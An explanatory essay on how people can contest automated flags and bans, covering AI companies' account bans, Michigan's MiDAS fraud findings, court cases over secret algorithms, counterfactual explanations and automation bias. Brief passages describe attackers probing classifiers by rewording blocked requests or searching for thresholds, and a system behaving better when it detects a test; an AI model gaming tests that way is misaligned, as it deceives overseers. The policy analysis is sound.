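The overturn rate also depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who rejected every appeal would produce a rate of zero, which would look like a perfect record. The rate could have risen to 10.6% because Anthropic made more mistakes, reviewed appeals more carefully, or received better explanations from users. Some of the overturned bans may date from an earlier period than the appeals in the same row. The Supreme Court was cautious about reversal rates in Eldridge's case for similar reasons.

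European reporting rules don't yet show how often flags are wrong. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the EU's Digital Services Act template requires platforms to report how many complaints they received and whether they upheld or reversed the original decisions. These figures leave out everyone who never complained. Anthropic's report for May to December 2025 covers only some features of Claude.ai, and its overview describes the classifiers but gives no error rate.

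### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan shows how badly appeals can understate the number of mistakes. From October 2013 to August 2015, the state's unemployment agency used a computer system, MiDAS, to accuse people of fraud, sometimes with no staff involved. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that the state re-examined some of the findings and 93% were wrong. Associated Press (2017) gives the exact count as 20,965 overturned out of 22,427.

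The agency then reviewed the rest. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), people had appealed 4,955 findings and left 62,784 unchallenged. The agency reversed 85% of the unchallenged findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of those that involved staff. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) puts the total at 43,928 reversals. Appeals could have corrected at most 7% of all the findings.

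So most of the people who stayed silent had a good case. Some didn't appeal because of poor notice. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the state auditor found the agency hadn't properly notified people in 2014, so they couldn't appeal in time. Only 3.5% of Anthropic's bans were appealed, and we can't count the other 96.5% as correct, though the low appeal rate doesn't mean that its bans are as unreliable as Michigan's findings.

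The agency also often made the same mistake. An earlier update, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), covers 6,872 reversals in cases involving staff. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earned $6,000 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other seven. Averaged over 13 weeks, those wages make it look as if the person earned about $460 in every week of the claim. Staff who accepted that average reached the same false conclusion, so their involvement was not an independent check.

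Some reversals didn't prove the person innocent. The agency reversed findings based on averaged wages unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and many employers didn't. It also said that most of the people it cleared had received benefits they weren't entitled to, but without intending fraud. The system could therefore correctly identify an overpayment but wrongly label it fraud. A company can make a similar mistake if it infers a dangerous purpose because its classifier detected a dangerous topic.

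The agency agreed to refund $20.8 million. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a further $20 million settlement. The approval came more than eight years after the agency stopped relying on computer decisions alone.

### Discord's mistaken bans

Human reviewers can also find mistakes without correcting them. Discord, a chat service, compares uploaded images with known harmful material. Innocent images sometimes match, so staff are supposed to check each match while the system temporarily blocks the user from uploading anything else.

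According to GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026), a bug that began affecting accounts in May 2026 banned users and kept them banned even after staff had cleared them. It had affected about 8,200 accounts by early July, and then affected 200 more in one weekend over images with grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft screenshots. One user claimed that a Minecraft screenshot had led to a permanent suspension for child sexual abuse material (Dellinger, *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, 2026). Discord says it has restored every affected account, but a community note on its announcement disputes this (Windows Central, *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*, 2026).

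Discord has more than 200 million monthly users, so the bug hit roughly one in 24,000. That rate doesn't measure how reliable the matches were, because most users never had one. The count of 8,400 also excludes anyone the reviewers wrongly judged guilty. Discord's staff had already cleared thousands of people who were still locked out, so a daily count of such accounts, which should always be zero, would have exposed the bug in May.

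Mistaken matches could do more harm when they lead to a report. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American organisation that collects reports of child abuse material. Of these, 12,614 came from matching files against known material and 2,018 from a classifier that looks for new material. Anthropic doesn't say how many proved mistaken.

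### Re-checking a random sample

A company could estimate its error rate with a blind review of randomly chosen bans. It would draw, say, 1,000 bans, whether or not the users had appealed, and mix them with accounts it had flagged but not banned. Reviewers would see the evidence but not the score or the original decision, because people tend to agree with a decision they already know about. Two reviewers would judge each case separately, and a third would settle disagreements.

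If the reviewers found 50 mistakes among the 1,000 sampled bans, the error rate would be about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 6.5%. Applied to 11.4 million bans, that would mean between 430,000 and 740,000 mistaken ones. If two reviewers each spent half an hour on every case, the review would take about 1,000 hours, or six months of one person's work. That is little work for a company that bans millions of accounts. The company should also draw extra cases from rare categories such as biology, since a sample of all bans might contain only a few of them.

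Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) similarly recommend, in *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, that government benefits agencies regularly check whether a random sample of an AI system's outputs is correct and fair. Human decisions need the same checks. Martin and colleagues point out that nearly half of the denials in the main US food aid programme in 2022 either rested on a human's mistaken decision or lacked proper notice.

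A blind review checks whether a ban fits the company's rules and the evidence on file, but two reviewers can read the same ambiguous conversation, agree, and both be wrong about what the user wanted. In Michigan, 15% of the reversals in the staff-assisted cases came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. The company should therefore ask some users in its sample to explain themselves before it counts their bans as correct.

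## What must a flagged person be told in order to contest the flag?

Users can explain themselves only if they know what the company thinks they did. A notice that says "suspicious activity" gives an innocent person nothing to answer. A more precise notice may not help much either, because someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 still can't tell whether the company used the right data or whether a similar user would have got the same score. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) argues that lawmakers and researchers have confused explanation with contestation. An explanation tells people why an organisation made a decision, but to contest the decision they have to be able to check whether it was correct, which usually takes evidence.

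A flagged person should be able to get a review without first having enough evidence to overturn the flag. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish information that would overturn a decision from information that shows a serious possibility of error. They think a decision is contestable if the person has enough information to trigger a review.

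### Five ways a challenge fails

Stewart describes five points at which a challenge can break down:

- The person gets no reason. OpenAI's "This content can't be shown" is an example.
- The person gets a reason but no evidence. Google told Dunnagan that a bot had created or used his account, but not what led it to think so.
- The person has evidence but nowhere to take it. When OpenAI blocks a developer's customer, the customer can't appeal to OpenAI.
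- The person can appeal, but nobody has said what would count as a good answer.
- The person wins and nothing changes. Discord's staff cleared thousands of users who remained locked out.

If a company fixes only one of these problems, the user may just run into the next. Stewart thinks most laws and most research on explainable AI deal only with the missing reason, partly because sending people a statement is easier than building something they can test.

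### What happened in 168 cases

To see whether access to evidence affects success, Stewart collected 168 legal and regulatory cases from 2012 to 2025 in which people challenged an algorithm's part in a decision about them. The cases concerned hiring, housing, credit, health care, policing, government benefits and online platforms. Challengers had "full" access if they obtained the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and "partial" access if they had only outputs or general patterns. A case counted as a success if the challengers won in court, obtained a court order or a regulator's finding, or settled for at least $50,000.

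| Access to evidence | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among the resolved cases, 101 of the 109 with access succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without it. The one success without access came from California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry, much as Google restored Dunnagan's account. All six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms. Stewart attributes these failures to a US law that shields platforms from many claims, regardless of the evidence.

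The quality of the explanation seemed to make no difference. Challengers with access to evidence succeeded in 92% to 94% of cases whether they received a detailed explanation, a vague one or none. The four challengers who had a detailed explanation but no access to evidence all lost.

These figures are much weaker than they look. Stewart classified every case alone, then reclassified 50 of them two weeks later and reached the same view about access in 47. That shows consistency, but another researcher might have classified them differently. The paper's tables are also inconsistent, giving both 11 and 13 as the number of resolved cases without access. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make specific, testable claims about the system, and no access if their claims stayed general. This favours the result, because specific claims would probably do better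 anyway. According to Stewart's notes, three of the defeats without access were due to arbitration clauses that kept Uber and Lyft drivers out of court.

Selection is a bigger problem. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may order disclosure more readily in cases that look strong, and a company that fears what its records will reveal may settle. Suppose strong complaints always won and weak ones always lost, with or without evidence. If judges ordered disclosure only in the strong ones, the people with evidence would be exactly the people who won.

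Stewart accepts this and doesn't claim that access causes success, arguing instead that it is unfair for people to lose because they never saw the evidence rather than because it is against them. That argument is convincing without the statistics, which mainly show how rarely anyone gets to a judgment without evidence.

### Counterfactual explanations

The most popular way to explain a model's decision without revealing the model is a counterfactual explanation, which describes what would have had to be different for the decision to change. A typical example is "You would have got the loan if your income were $5,000 higher." A program finds the explanation by trying changes to the person's data until one reverses the decision, usually looking for the smallest change that works.

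Suppose a company flags accounts that score above 60 points. Its model adds 30 points for a login from a new country, 25 for a year without activity and 20 for starting a free trial that day. A user with all three features scores 75, so three counterfactuals are true:

- without the free trial, the score would have been 55;
- without the year of inactivity, it would have been 50;
- without the login from a new country, it would have been 45.

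Any of these changes would have prevented the flag. If the program looks for the smallest change in the score, it will show the user the one about the free trial. That helps the user avoid a flag next time, which researchers call recourse. But if the user was at home and the company's location database was wrong, only the counterfactual about the country would reveal the mistake, and the user may never see it.

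Several different explanations of one decision can all be true, which Huang and Grote call the Rashomon problem. A company that doesn't want to admit a mistake can choose a true explanation that hides it. Huang and Grote add that the facts a person needs for an appeal are rarely the ones that help with recourse, which means changing something to get a better decision. A rejected job applicant can get more experience but can't change race, so a program that searches for practical advice will skip the counterfactual that would expose discrimination.

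Counterfactuals best support a challenge when they involve a fact that the decision-maker had no right to use. "You would have got an interview if you had been white" should be enough to trigger a review. Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, had a harder case after employers rejected him for low-skilled service jobs following personality tests. A counterfactual could show that he would have got an interview with different test results, but he would also have to show that his condition lowered the results and didn't affect his work. Counterfactuals that change only one fact at a time can also miss discrimination. A model might reject a Black woman whom it would have accepted as a white man, even though changing only her race or only her sex would make no difference. With ten suspect facts, there are 1,023 combinations to check.

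Counterfactuals can also help someone argue that a generally accurate model is wrong about them. Huang and Grote imagine a vegan whom a hospital's model rates as likely to develop chronic fatigue because of his diet. Vegan diets often lack iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much of it. The counterfactual shows him which pattern the model relied on, but he needs medical knowledge to see why it doesn't fit him. A professional who tests software for flaws can more easily explain why a flag is wrong. If a company says the account would not have been flagged without the requests for attack code, the tester already knows that clients paid for that work.

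Counterfactuals are a roundabout way to find plain errors in the data. It is easier to show people the record and ask whether it is right. In the example above, the user would spot the wrong country in a few seconds.

### Letting the user ask the questions

Both papers propose letting flagged people choose which facts to change. Huang and Grote would give them a limited number of queries and a case worker to help. In Stewart's version, called counterfactual interrogation, a person has 30 days after a decision to request access to a test copy of the system. They can then submit up to 50 altered versions of their data and see the resulting scores. The organisation must use the version of the model that made the original decision, and if it has deleted that version, the person gets the benefit of the doubt.

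Stewart's example is Maria, a 58-year-old engineer whose job application scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 and the score rises to 0.71. The employer must now explain why the date matters, though the change in score doesn't prove age discrimination or get her the job.

Chatbot users already do something like this when they reword a blocked request, as OpenAI suggests. But OpenAI also counts risky-looking requests when it decides which accounts need extra checks, and someone who tries ten wordings in a row looks like an attacker searching for a way around the block. A fair test would have to keep those attempts off the user's record.

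Even unlimited tests wouldn't settle many of these disputes, because they don't show why the person asked. If a toxicologist replaces "ricin" with "aspirin" and the block disappears, the toxicologist learns only that the classifier reacts to a deadly poison, as it should. Lawfare recommends letting people who face automated government decisions present relevant facts that the system didn't consider. For AI users, a contract or an employer's letter showing why they asked will often be more useful than 50 test queries.

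### When secrecy lost in court

Calls for usable evidence predate these proposals. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) credits Danielle Citron with an early argument that automation upsets the traditional safeguards of due process. In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron called for new safeguards designed for decisions that officials hand to software, including an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each decision. Idaho and Houston later adopted systems that gave people no comparable record, and both were challenged in court.

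Idaho pays for home care for adults with developmental disabilities, about 3,600 of whom were in the programme. An assessor recorded each person's need for help with things like eating and dressing, and software turned the answers into a yearly budget. In 2011 the state sent letters cutting some budgets, by as much as 42% according to the complaint from ACLU of Idaho (2019). The letters didn't explain why, and the state called its formula a trade secret. A federal judge, Lynn Winmill, stopped the cuts and later rejected a notice that listed only factors that might have affected a budget. The Spokesman-Review's *On Medicaid cuts* (2014) quotes his objection that the notice didn't explain "which combination of factors actually affected each participant's budget".

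Once the plaintiffs could examine the formula, its faults became obvious. The state had started with 3,512 records but built the tool from only 733, because many of the others had errors or gaps. One of those excluded listed a budget of $24 million. When staff reconsidered budgets set by the tool, they increased 62% of them, but the state had abolished that step. If mostly people with inadequate budgets asked for reconsideration, 62% exaggerates the overall error rate. The state itself estimated that up to 15% of participants might need more than the tool gave them.

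The *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) of the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho describes an appeals process with nearly all of Stewart's failures. The state didn't explain why it had refused an informal review. It banned the scored assessment booklet from hearings. A budget could rise only if "health and safety" required it, but nobody had defined those words. A hearing officer could send a case back but couldn't change the budget.

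The booklet's publisher argued that copies would reduce its sales and let people prepare their answers. Winmill replied that participants couldn't prove a scoring error without the scores, and that a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The state could limit the harm by releasing only the necessary pages, under an order restricting their use. He told the state to submit plans for releasing the pages this way, defining "health and safety", testing the tool regularly, and making sure that each participant had a competent helper before a review. About 39% of participants had no legal guardian.

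The participants won their challenge to the secrecy, but ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the state has yet to introduce a fair replacement, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the work.

Houston's public school district judged teachers by their pupils' progress in tests, using a score from the software company SAS. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which never checked the scores. An expert for the teachers couldn't reproduce them, despite having far more access than any teacher. The district told teachers it wouldn't recalculate one person's score because it would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's score.

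The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas's *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) compares the teachers to two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. Their urine samples no longer existed, so the controllers couldn't have them retested, and an appeal court ruled that a description of the laboratory's methods was no substitute. Judge Stephen Smith thought the teachers needed a similar chance to test their scores. He wrote that if a public body can't give people a fair chance to challenge a secret algorithm, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", and he didn't make SAS publish anything.

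Loomis had lost a similar argument about trade secrets the year before, but the judge in his case had given other reasons for the sentence. Smith didn't believe that Houston's hearing officers could ignore a score that the district used to decide which teachers to remove. But his ruling only allowed the teachers' procedural claim to continue. He rejected their claim that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The teachers were therefore entitled to check a score even though it might well be good enough to use. The district settled and, according to the teachers' union AFT, agreed to restrict its use of the scores and pay $237,000 in legal costs.

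Smith's remedy would suit AI companies, although the Constitution doesn't require it of them. If a company can't disclose enough about a classifier for users to challenge its flags, it could still use the classifier to send questions to a weaker model, but not to ban users permanently.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), the law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argued for a general right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process. They wanted it to supplement rules that govern whole systems, because a system can pass an audit and still be wrong about one person. They also pointed out that lawmakers can write such a right as precise rules or as a broad standard. A rule might list the documents an organisation must hand over within 30 days, while a standard might require a "meaningful" opportunity to respond. Rules are harder to evade, but a standard adapts better to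 unforeseen cases.

### Would an explanation help attackers?

Secrecy was fairly easy to reject in Idaho and Houston because few of the people involved were trying to deceive anyone. But a full explanation of a flag can show fraudsters and hackers how to avoid the next one. Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification, after a 2016 paper by Moritz Hardt and colleagues. In their model, the operator publishes a rule, and people then change their behaviour if they gain more from a better result than they lose by changing.

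Suppose a company flags every account that asks for attack code more than 20 times a day. It flags 100 attackers and 300 professional testers, so a quarter of the flags are right. After the company publishes the rule, 90 of the attackers cut back to 20 requests a day or spread their work over several accounts. The testers have nothing to hide, so they carry on. The company now flags 310 accounts, of which only ten, or about 3%, belong to attackers. Publishing the rule has helped the attackers and made a flag much weaker evidence against the testers.

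The company could plan for this by setting a lower published limit. If attackers will cut at most five requests a day to avoid a flag, a limit of 15 would flag all those who would otherwise send more than 20. But it would also flag honest testers who send between 16 and 20 and see no reason to cut back.

Secrecy is therefore more useful when the signal is easy to fake. Rewording a request takes almost no effort, while building up three years of genuine work for known clients takes a lot. Some changes people make to improve their scores also lower the real risk. A borrower who pays off debts to get a better credit score becomes a safer borrower, so the lender loses nothing by saying that debts count.

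Secrecy also protects companies less than they may hope, because attackers can experiment. If a company flags accounts that exceed a fixed limit between 1 and 1,000 requests, an attacker can find the limit in about ten trials by halving the remaining range each time. Innocent users don't run trials, so they may be the only people who never learn the rule. Attackers do lose some accounts in these trials, though, and a text classifier has no single limit to find.

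Stewart argues that 50 queries are far too few to map such a complicated system. That's true, but an attacker needs only one wording that gets a dangerous answer. Stewart also points out that American housing groups have tested landlords since 1968 by sending applicants who differ only in something like race, and that this hasn't led to a wave of cheating. But landlords have little to fear from an applicant who learns that they discriminate, whereas a weapons classifier exists to stop people who would exploit what they learned. Stewart accepts this difference for fraud, abuse prevention and national security, and would have a go-between do the testing there instead of the flagged person.

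### Naming the conduct but not the signal

A company can often tell users what they were flagged for without revealing how it detected them. It could write, "On November 3, your account asked for code to break into a hospital's network. We forbid this unless the owner has agreed. If you had permission, please send us the contract." This notice doesn't mention any classifier, score or threshold. Users already know what they wrote, so an attacker learns only that the request was noticed. That information is of some use to an attacker, but the notice also lets a security tester who had permission contest the flag.

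For a permanent ban, a useful notice would include:

- the rule that the company believes the user broke;
- the messages or actions it relied on, with dates;
- any recorded facts it used, such as a location, so that the user can correct them;
- the sort of evidence that would change the decision;
- who can reverse the ban, and how long that should take.

A user who is switched to a fallback model needs to be told much less. Anthropic already tells users when it has switched models, and also naming the topic that caused the switch would be enough for most of them.

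The approach works less well when the company hasn't seen any misconduct and is relying on signals alone, as Google was with Dunnagan. He could have explained the sudden trial in one sentence if Google had mentioned it. But a fraudster who was told the same fact would know to wait before starting a trial, so a company might reasonably withhold it until the user has passed an identity check.

Where a system can't explain individual decisions, Abiri suggests short letters in plain language, with a reliable way to ask for a second look. But these letters could all say the same thing. Idaho's notices were in plain language too. Each letter should include at least one fact about the recipient that they could dispute. Discord, for instance, could have identified the chessboard picture that caused a ban without revealing how its matching system works.

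Sometimes even this notice would do harm, for example when a company has just reported the person to the police. The company can then delay the notice, but it should set a date for reconsidering the delay.

### The no-fly list

The US government made the most extreme case for secrecy when it defended the No-Fly List, which bars suspected terrorists from commercial flights. Officials could add someone on "reasonable suspicion". Travellers who couldn't board a plane could complain to the Department of Homeland Security, but the department would neither confirm nor deny that they were on the list. If they went to court, the government showed its evidence only to the judge.

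Thirteen Americans who had been barred from flying sued in *Latif v. Holder*. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order* (2014) describes what happened to some of them. Ayman Latif, a former Marine living in Egypt with his family, lost disability benefits of $899 a month because he couldn't fly home for a medical assessment. Raymond Knaeble, an Army veteran, took 12 days to get home from Colombia, and officials repeatedly detained and searched him on the way. The judge ruled the complaints procedure unconstitutional. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Latif v. U.S. Department of Justice*, she found that it neither gave the plaintiffs adequate reasons nor let them mount a meaningful challenge.

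In April 2015 the government said it would start telling citizens and permanent residents whether they were on the No Fly List, and might give reasons. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Defendants' Cross-Motion for Summary Judgment* (2015) describes this as disclosure "where possible" without harming national security. The remaining plaintiffs objected that they still had no proper notice, evidence or hearing, according to the ACLU's *Kashem, et al. v. Barr, et al*. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), a federal appeals court upheld the new procedure and held that the criteria for the list weren't too vague merely because they required a prediction of future crime (Justia, *Kashem v. Barr, No. 17-35634 (9th Cir. 2019)*, 2019). The government had never charged the four men who brought the appeal, and by then each had been unable to fly for more than nine years, according to the ACLU (2019), which represented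 them.

The 2015 change was still worthwhile. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Databases and the No Fly List* notes that some travellers had trouble only because their names resembled a name on the list. They can clear up the confusion with a passport, without seeing any intelligence. Telling people their status also ends their uncertainty about whether to buy a ticket. But the change does little for someone who is on the list because an informant lied, since that person is now given a reason but still can't see the evidence for it.

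The government sometimes takes people off the no-fly list while their lawsuits are under way, as Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues acknowledge in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2023). These people can fly again, but they may never find out what the government had against them or whether they could be listed again.

### A representative who sees the secret evidence

Britain tried to solve the same problem with special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers who see the secret evidence and argue for the person in a closed hearing. Parliament created them in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised a system that gave people no effective way to answer such evidence. Special advocates can press for more disclosure and point out contradictions or weak sources. The No-Fly plaintiffs' own lawyers could do none of this with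 evidence they never saw.

After seeing the secret material, the advocate normally can't discuss the case with the person they represent without permission. Suppose the evidence says that a man met a terrorist in Leeds on a certain day. He may have been in hospital that day, but the advocate can't ask him, and he doesn't know that it matters. The advocate can test whether the government's evidence is consistent but often can't supply an innocent explanation.

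Britain's control orders imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. In 2009 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled in *AF (No 3)* that these suspects must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions, even if the government would rather keep the allegations secret. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges, agreed only because the European court had already decided the point. He thought its decision was wrong and might destroy the control order system. As in Houston, the government could keep its secrets if it stopped using them against people, and it later revoked the orders against two of the men rather than disclose more.

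Stewart proposes licensed representatives for people flagged by fraud and abuse systems. They would examine the system, tell their clients whatever was safe to reveal, and lose their licences if they leaked the rest. They could be valuable to someone permanently banned by a company for supposedly planning an attack. They would need to learn from the British experience and be free to ask clients about specific conduct, which they can do without describing the classifier. Using representatives routinely would be far too expensive. If each of the 398,000 appeals that Anthropic received in the first half of 2026 took one hour, the work would require about 400 full-time people.

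### Testing by an independent body

An outside body could check the secret parts of a system for everyone at once. Stewart suggests that regulators send it test cases without warning and publish its error rates for different groups. The tests have to resemble ordinary use, because a company could program its system to behave better when it detects a test, as some carmakers did to pass emissions tests.

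The same body could examine individual cases if the company keeps the original data and the version of the model it used. It could rerun the score to check that the company had calculated it correctly. That would have given Houston's teachers much of what they wanted while letting SAS keep its code private. But a correct calculation can still lead to the wrong conclusion. The inspector can't tell whether a tester had permission to break into a hospital's network, and the tester can't prove it without knowing which hospital the flag is about.

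## Must a human being hear the appeal?

Once the security tester knows which hospital the flag is about, they can send in the contract, and a person or a piece of software has to read it. According to *The right to human decision*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, many governments and blocs have endorsed human review of important AI decisions, including the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States. Whether human review helps depends on how well people review software's decisions, and the evidence on that is mixed.

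### The case for a human decision

Binns (2022) defends human discretion in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, arguing that only human judgement can properly assess a case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. For example, a classifier may group a question about poisoning a duke with other questions about poison, while a person can see that the user is writing a play and decide that this matters even if no rule mentions plays. But the difference was greater when most risk tools accepted only a fixed list of facts. A current language model can also read a script or a contract and work out why it is relevant.

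Solove and Matsumi (2024) add that automated decisions often rely too much on facts that are easy to count, and that algorithms aren't ready for the emotional and moral side of decisions about people. They concede that humans often perform badly when reviewing an algorithm's output.

The philosopher Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that handing grave decisions to AI fails to respect the people affected and weakens the decision-makers' own moral abilities, even if the AI is never wrong. In Susienka's view, a person sentenced to life in prison or refused insurance coverage for a life-saving treatment deserves a decision-maker who appreciates what the decision means for their life. Somebody also has to take responsibility for the decision, which involves more than being available to blame if it goes wrong.

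Susienka limits this claim to high-stakes decisions, mainly between people whose roles create duties, such as a judge and a defendant. A chatbot company and its customer have a more limited relationship, so the argument doesn't obviously cover account suspensions. It is more convincing when the company reports a customer to the police, but even then, a reviewer with one minute per case can't take much responsibility for the result.

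### Huq's case for better machines

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, rejects a general right to have a human decide. Huq discusses a case that seems to support such a right. An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, and she lost federal housing assistance as a result. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious person looked into it.

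Human review is an imperfect remedy, Huq points out, because undeserving applicants (the "Elizabeth Taylors") will appeal too, and a reviewer can't always tell them apart from deserving ones (the "Catherines"). Money and education may also determine who appeals. *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, a shorter version of the argument in Psyche, gives the hypothetical example of wealthy parents who persuade reviewers to raise grades that were correctly low.

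Suppose a company bans 1,000 accounts and 50 of the bans are wrong. Twenty of the wrongly banned users appeal, and so do 100 of the correctly banned users. A reviewer who judges 90% of each group correctly restores 18 wrongly banned users and 10 correctly banned ones, so the number of mistakes falls from 50 to 42. If the reviewer is right only 80% of the time, 16 wrongly banned users and 20 correctly banned ones return, and the number of mistakes rises to 54.

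Those totals count all mistakes as equally bad. If a wrongful ban is more than 1.25 times as bad as a wrongful restoration, even the 80% reviewer does more good than harm. A wrongful ban is probably that much worse in spam cases, because the company can ban a spammer again, but probably not in cases of suspected attack planning.

Huq cites older studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk tool made its predictions less accurate overall. Differences between federal judges' sentences also grew sharply, and in some places almost doubled, after the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005.

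Huq also doubts that a human decision is always more dignified. A hurried official may dislike you, and you may have to discuss your failings with a powerful stranger. Someone whose chats about intrusive thoughts set off a classifier might well prefer that no employee read them.

Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead, made by a tool that doesn't rely on flawed data and meets common industry standards of performance. If Taylor's case exposes bad records, the government should correct them for everyone. Michigan's fraud findings support this approach, since the state's own review corrected far more mistakes than appeals could have. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) makes a related proposal that courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI against set standards. One audit can cover many decisions, so it costs less than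 examining each one.

But a company wouldn't learn about the tester's contract from an audit. Huq would address missing information by improving the tool's data, which works for facts that a company can collect about everyone, but it can't ask every user for a contract in advance. Huq also accepts that machines are unsuited to decisions with a moral element or too little historical data, and a suspected plot to build a weapon may have both problems. Companies therefore still need appeals, though a person may not have to decide all of them.

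### How Virginia's judges used risk scores

In the early 2000s, Virginia began giving judges risk scores for nonviolent felony offenders and sex offenders. The state wanted to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison and allow longer sentences for high-risk sex offenders. Judges could ignore the recommendations.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared nonviolent offenders whose scores fell just below or just above a cutoff. Their scores were close, so the two groups were very similar, but the tool recommended an alternative to prison or jail only for those below the cutoff. That group was 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. The scores therefore influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one.

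To measure the tool's overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared how outcomes changed for defendants it covered and for those it didn't. Among nonviolent offenders, the overall imprisonment rate stayed about the same, and there was no robust evidence that fewer people reoffended. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

Judges were especially lenient with young defendants, who scored high because young people reoffend more often. The tool raised young defendants' chance of imprisonment by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increase was 15 points. Judges have long given young people lighter sentences because they consider them less to blame, which a risk score doesn't measure. In the published version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) also conclude that the judges departed from the recommendations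 systematically, which suggests they had aims other than predicting reoffending. Studies that measure only whether overrides made predictions less accurate, like those Huq cites, would count this leniency as a failure.

Judges' discretion also helped widen racial disparities in sentencing in the courts that responded most to the tool, because judges there treated white defendants with high scores more leniently than Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no such change statewide.

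A reviewer at an AI company has fewer aims to balance than a judge. Still, a teenager's first offence might deserve a short suspension instead of the standard ban, and a reviewer whose only task is to confirm the classifier's finding can't reduce the penalty.

### Why reviewers follow the machine

People often accept what an automated system tells them and overlook evidence against it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) gives this as one of the main reasons to doubt that human oversight works. Of the 41 policies Green examined, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machines. An agency can avoid these restrictions by having an employee click "approve". Stricter policies demand "meaningful" oversight, in which the official can overrule the algorithm, understands it and considers other evidence.

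Green argues that even these conditions rarely help. In one study, police in London judged a facial recognition system's matches correct three times as often as they were. In some experiments, explaining an algorithm's advice made people trust it more even when it was wrong. But child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their tool's errors. Green also thinks weak oversight can do harm by reassuring the public about a bad tool and shifting blame from the agency's leaders to front-line employees. Green would require agencies to show that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

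The design of a review form can make automation bias worse. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly suggested by an AI, against tables in company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether participants had to supply the right figure when they rejected a suggestion, whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, and whether accurate work earned a bonus.

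Participants who had to supply corrections let more wrong figures through. Bonuses had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, though the researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain the difference. An appeals system would create the same problem if reviewers could uphold a ban with one click but had to write a justification for lifting it.

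Professional reviewers may be less prone to automation bias than online volunteers, who have little reason to care about emissions tables. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't, and the evidence for it was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the bias also seems to vary with the interface and with accountability, both of which a company can change.

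Reviewers at an advertising technology company marked many more scenes in AI-generated video ads wrong when they could see an AI's findings. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026), they checked the ads for errors in how the product appeared. With the findings on screen, a majority of reviewers marked 58% of the scenes wrong. Two reviewers who later saw the same 60 ads without the findings marked 26% on average. One of these two had seen the ads with the findings two weeks earlier and marked 57% of scenes wrong then, compared with 19% without them.

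Nobody knows which marks were right. The AI may have found real flaws that people missed, or reviewers may have accepted flaws that weren't there. Reviewers accepted 75% of the AI's product findings in the main test, but only 46% of its flags were right on other scenes, which people had labelled without seeing its output. The ads in the main test probably had more flaws, so the gap doesn't prove that reviewers trusted the AI too much.

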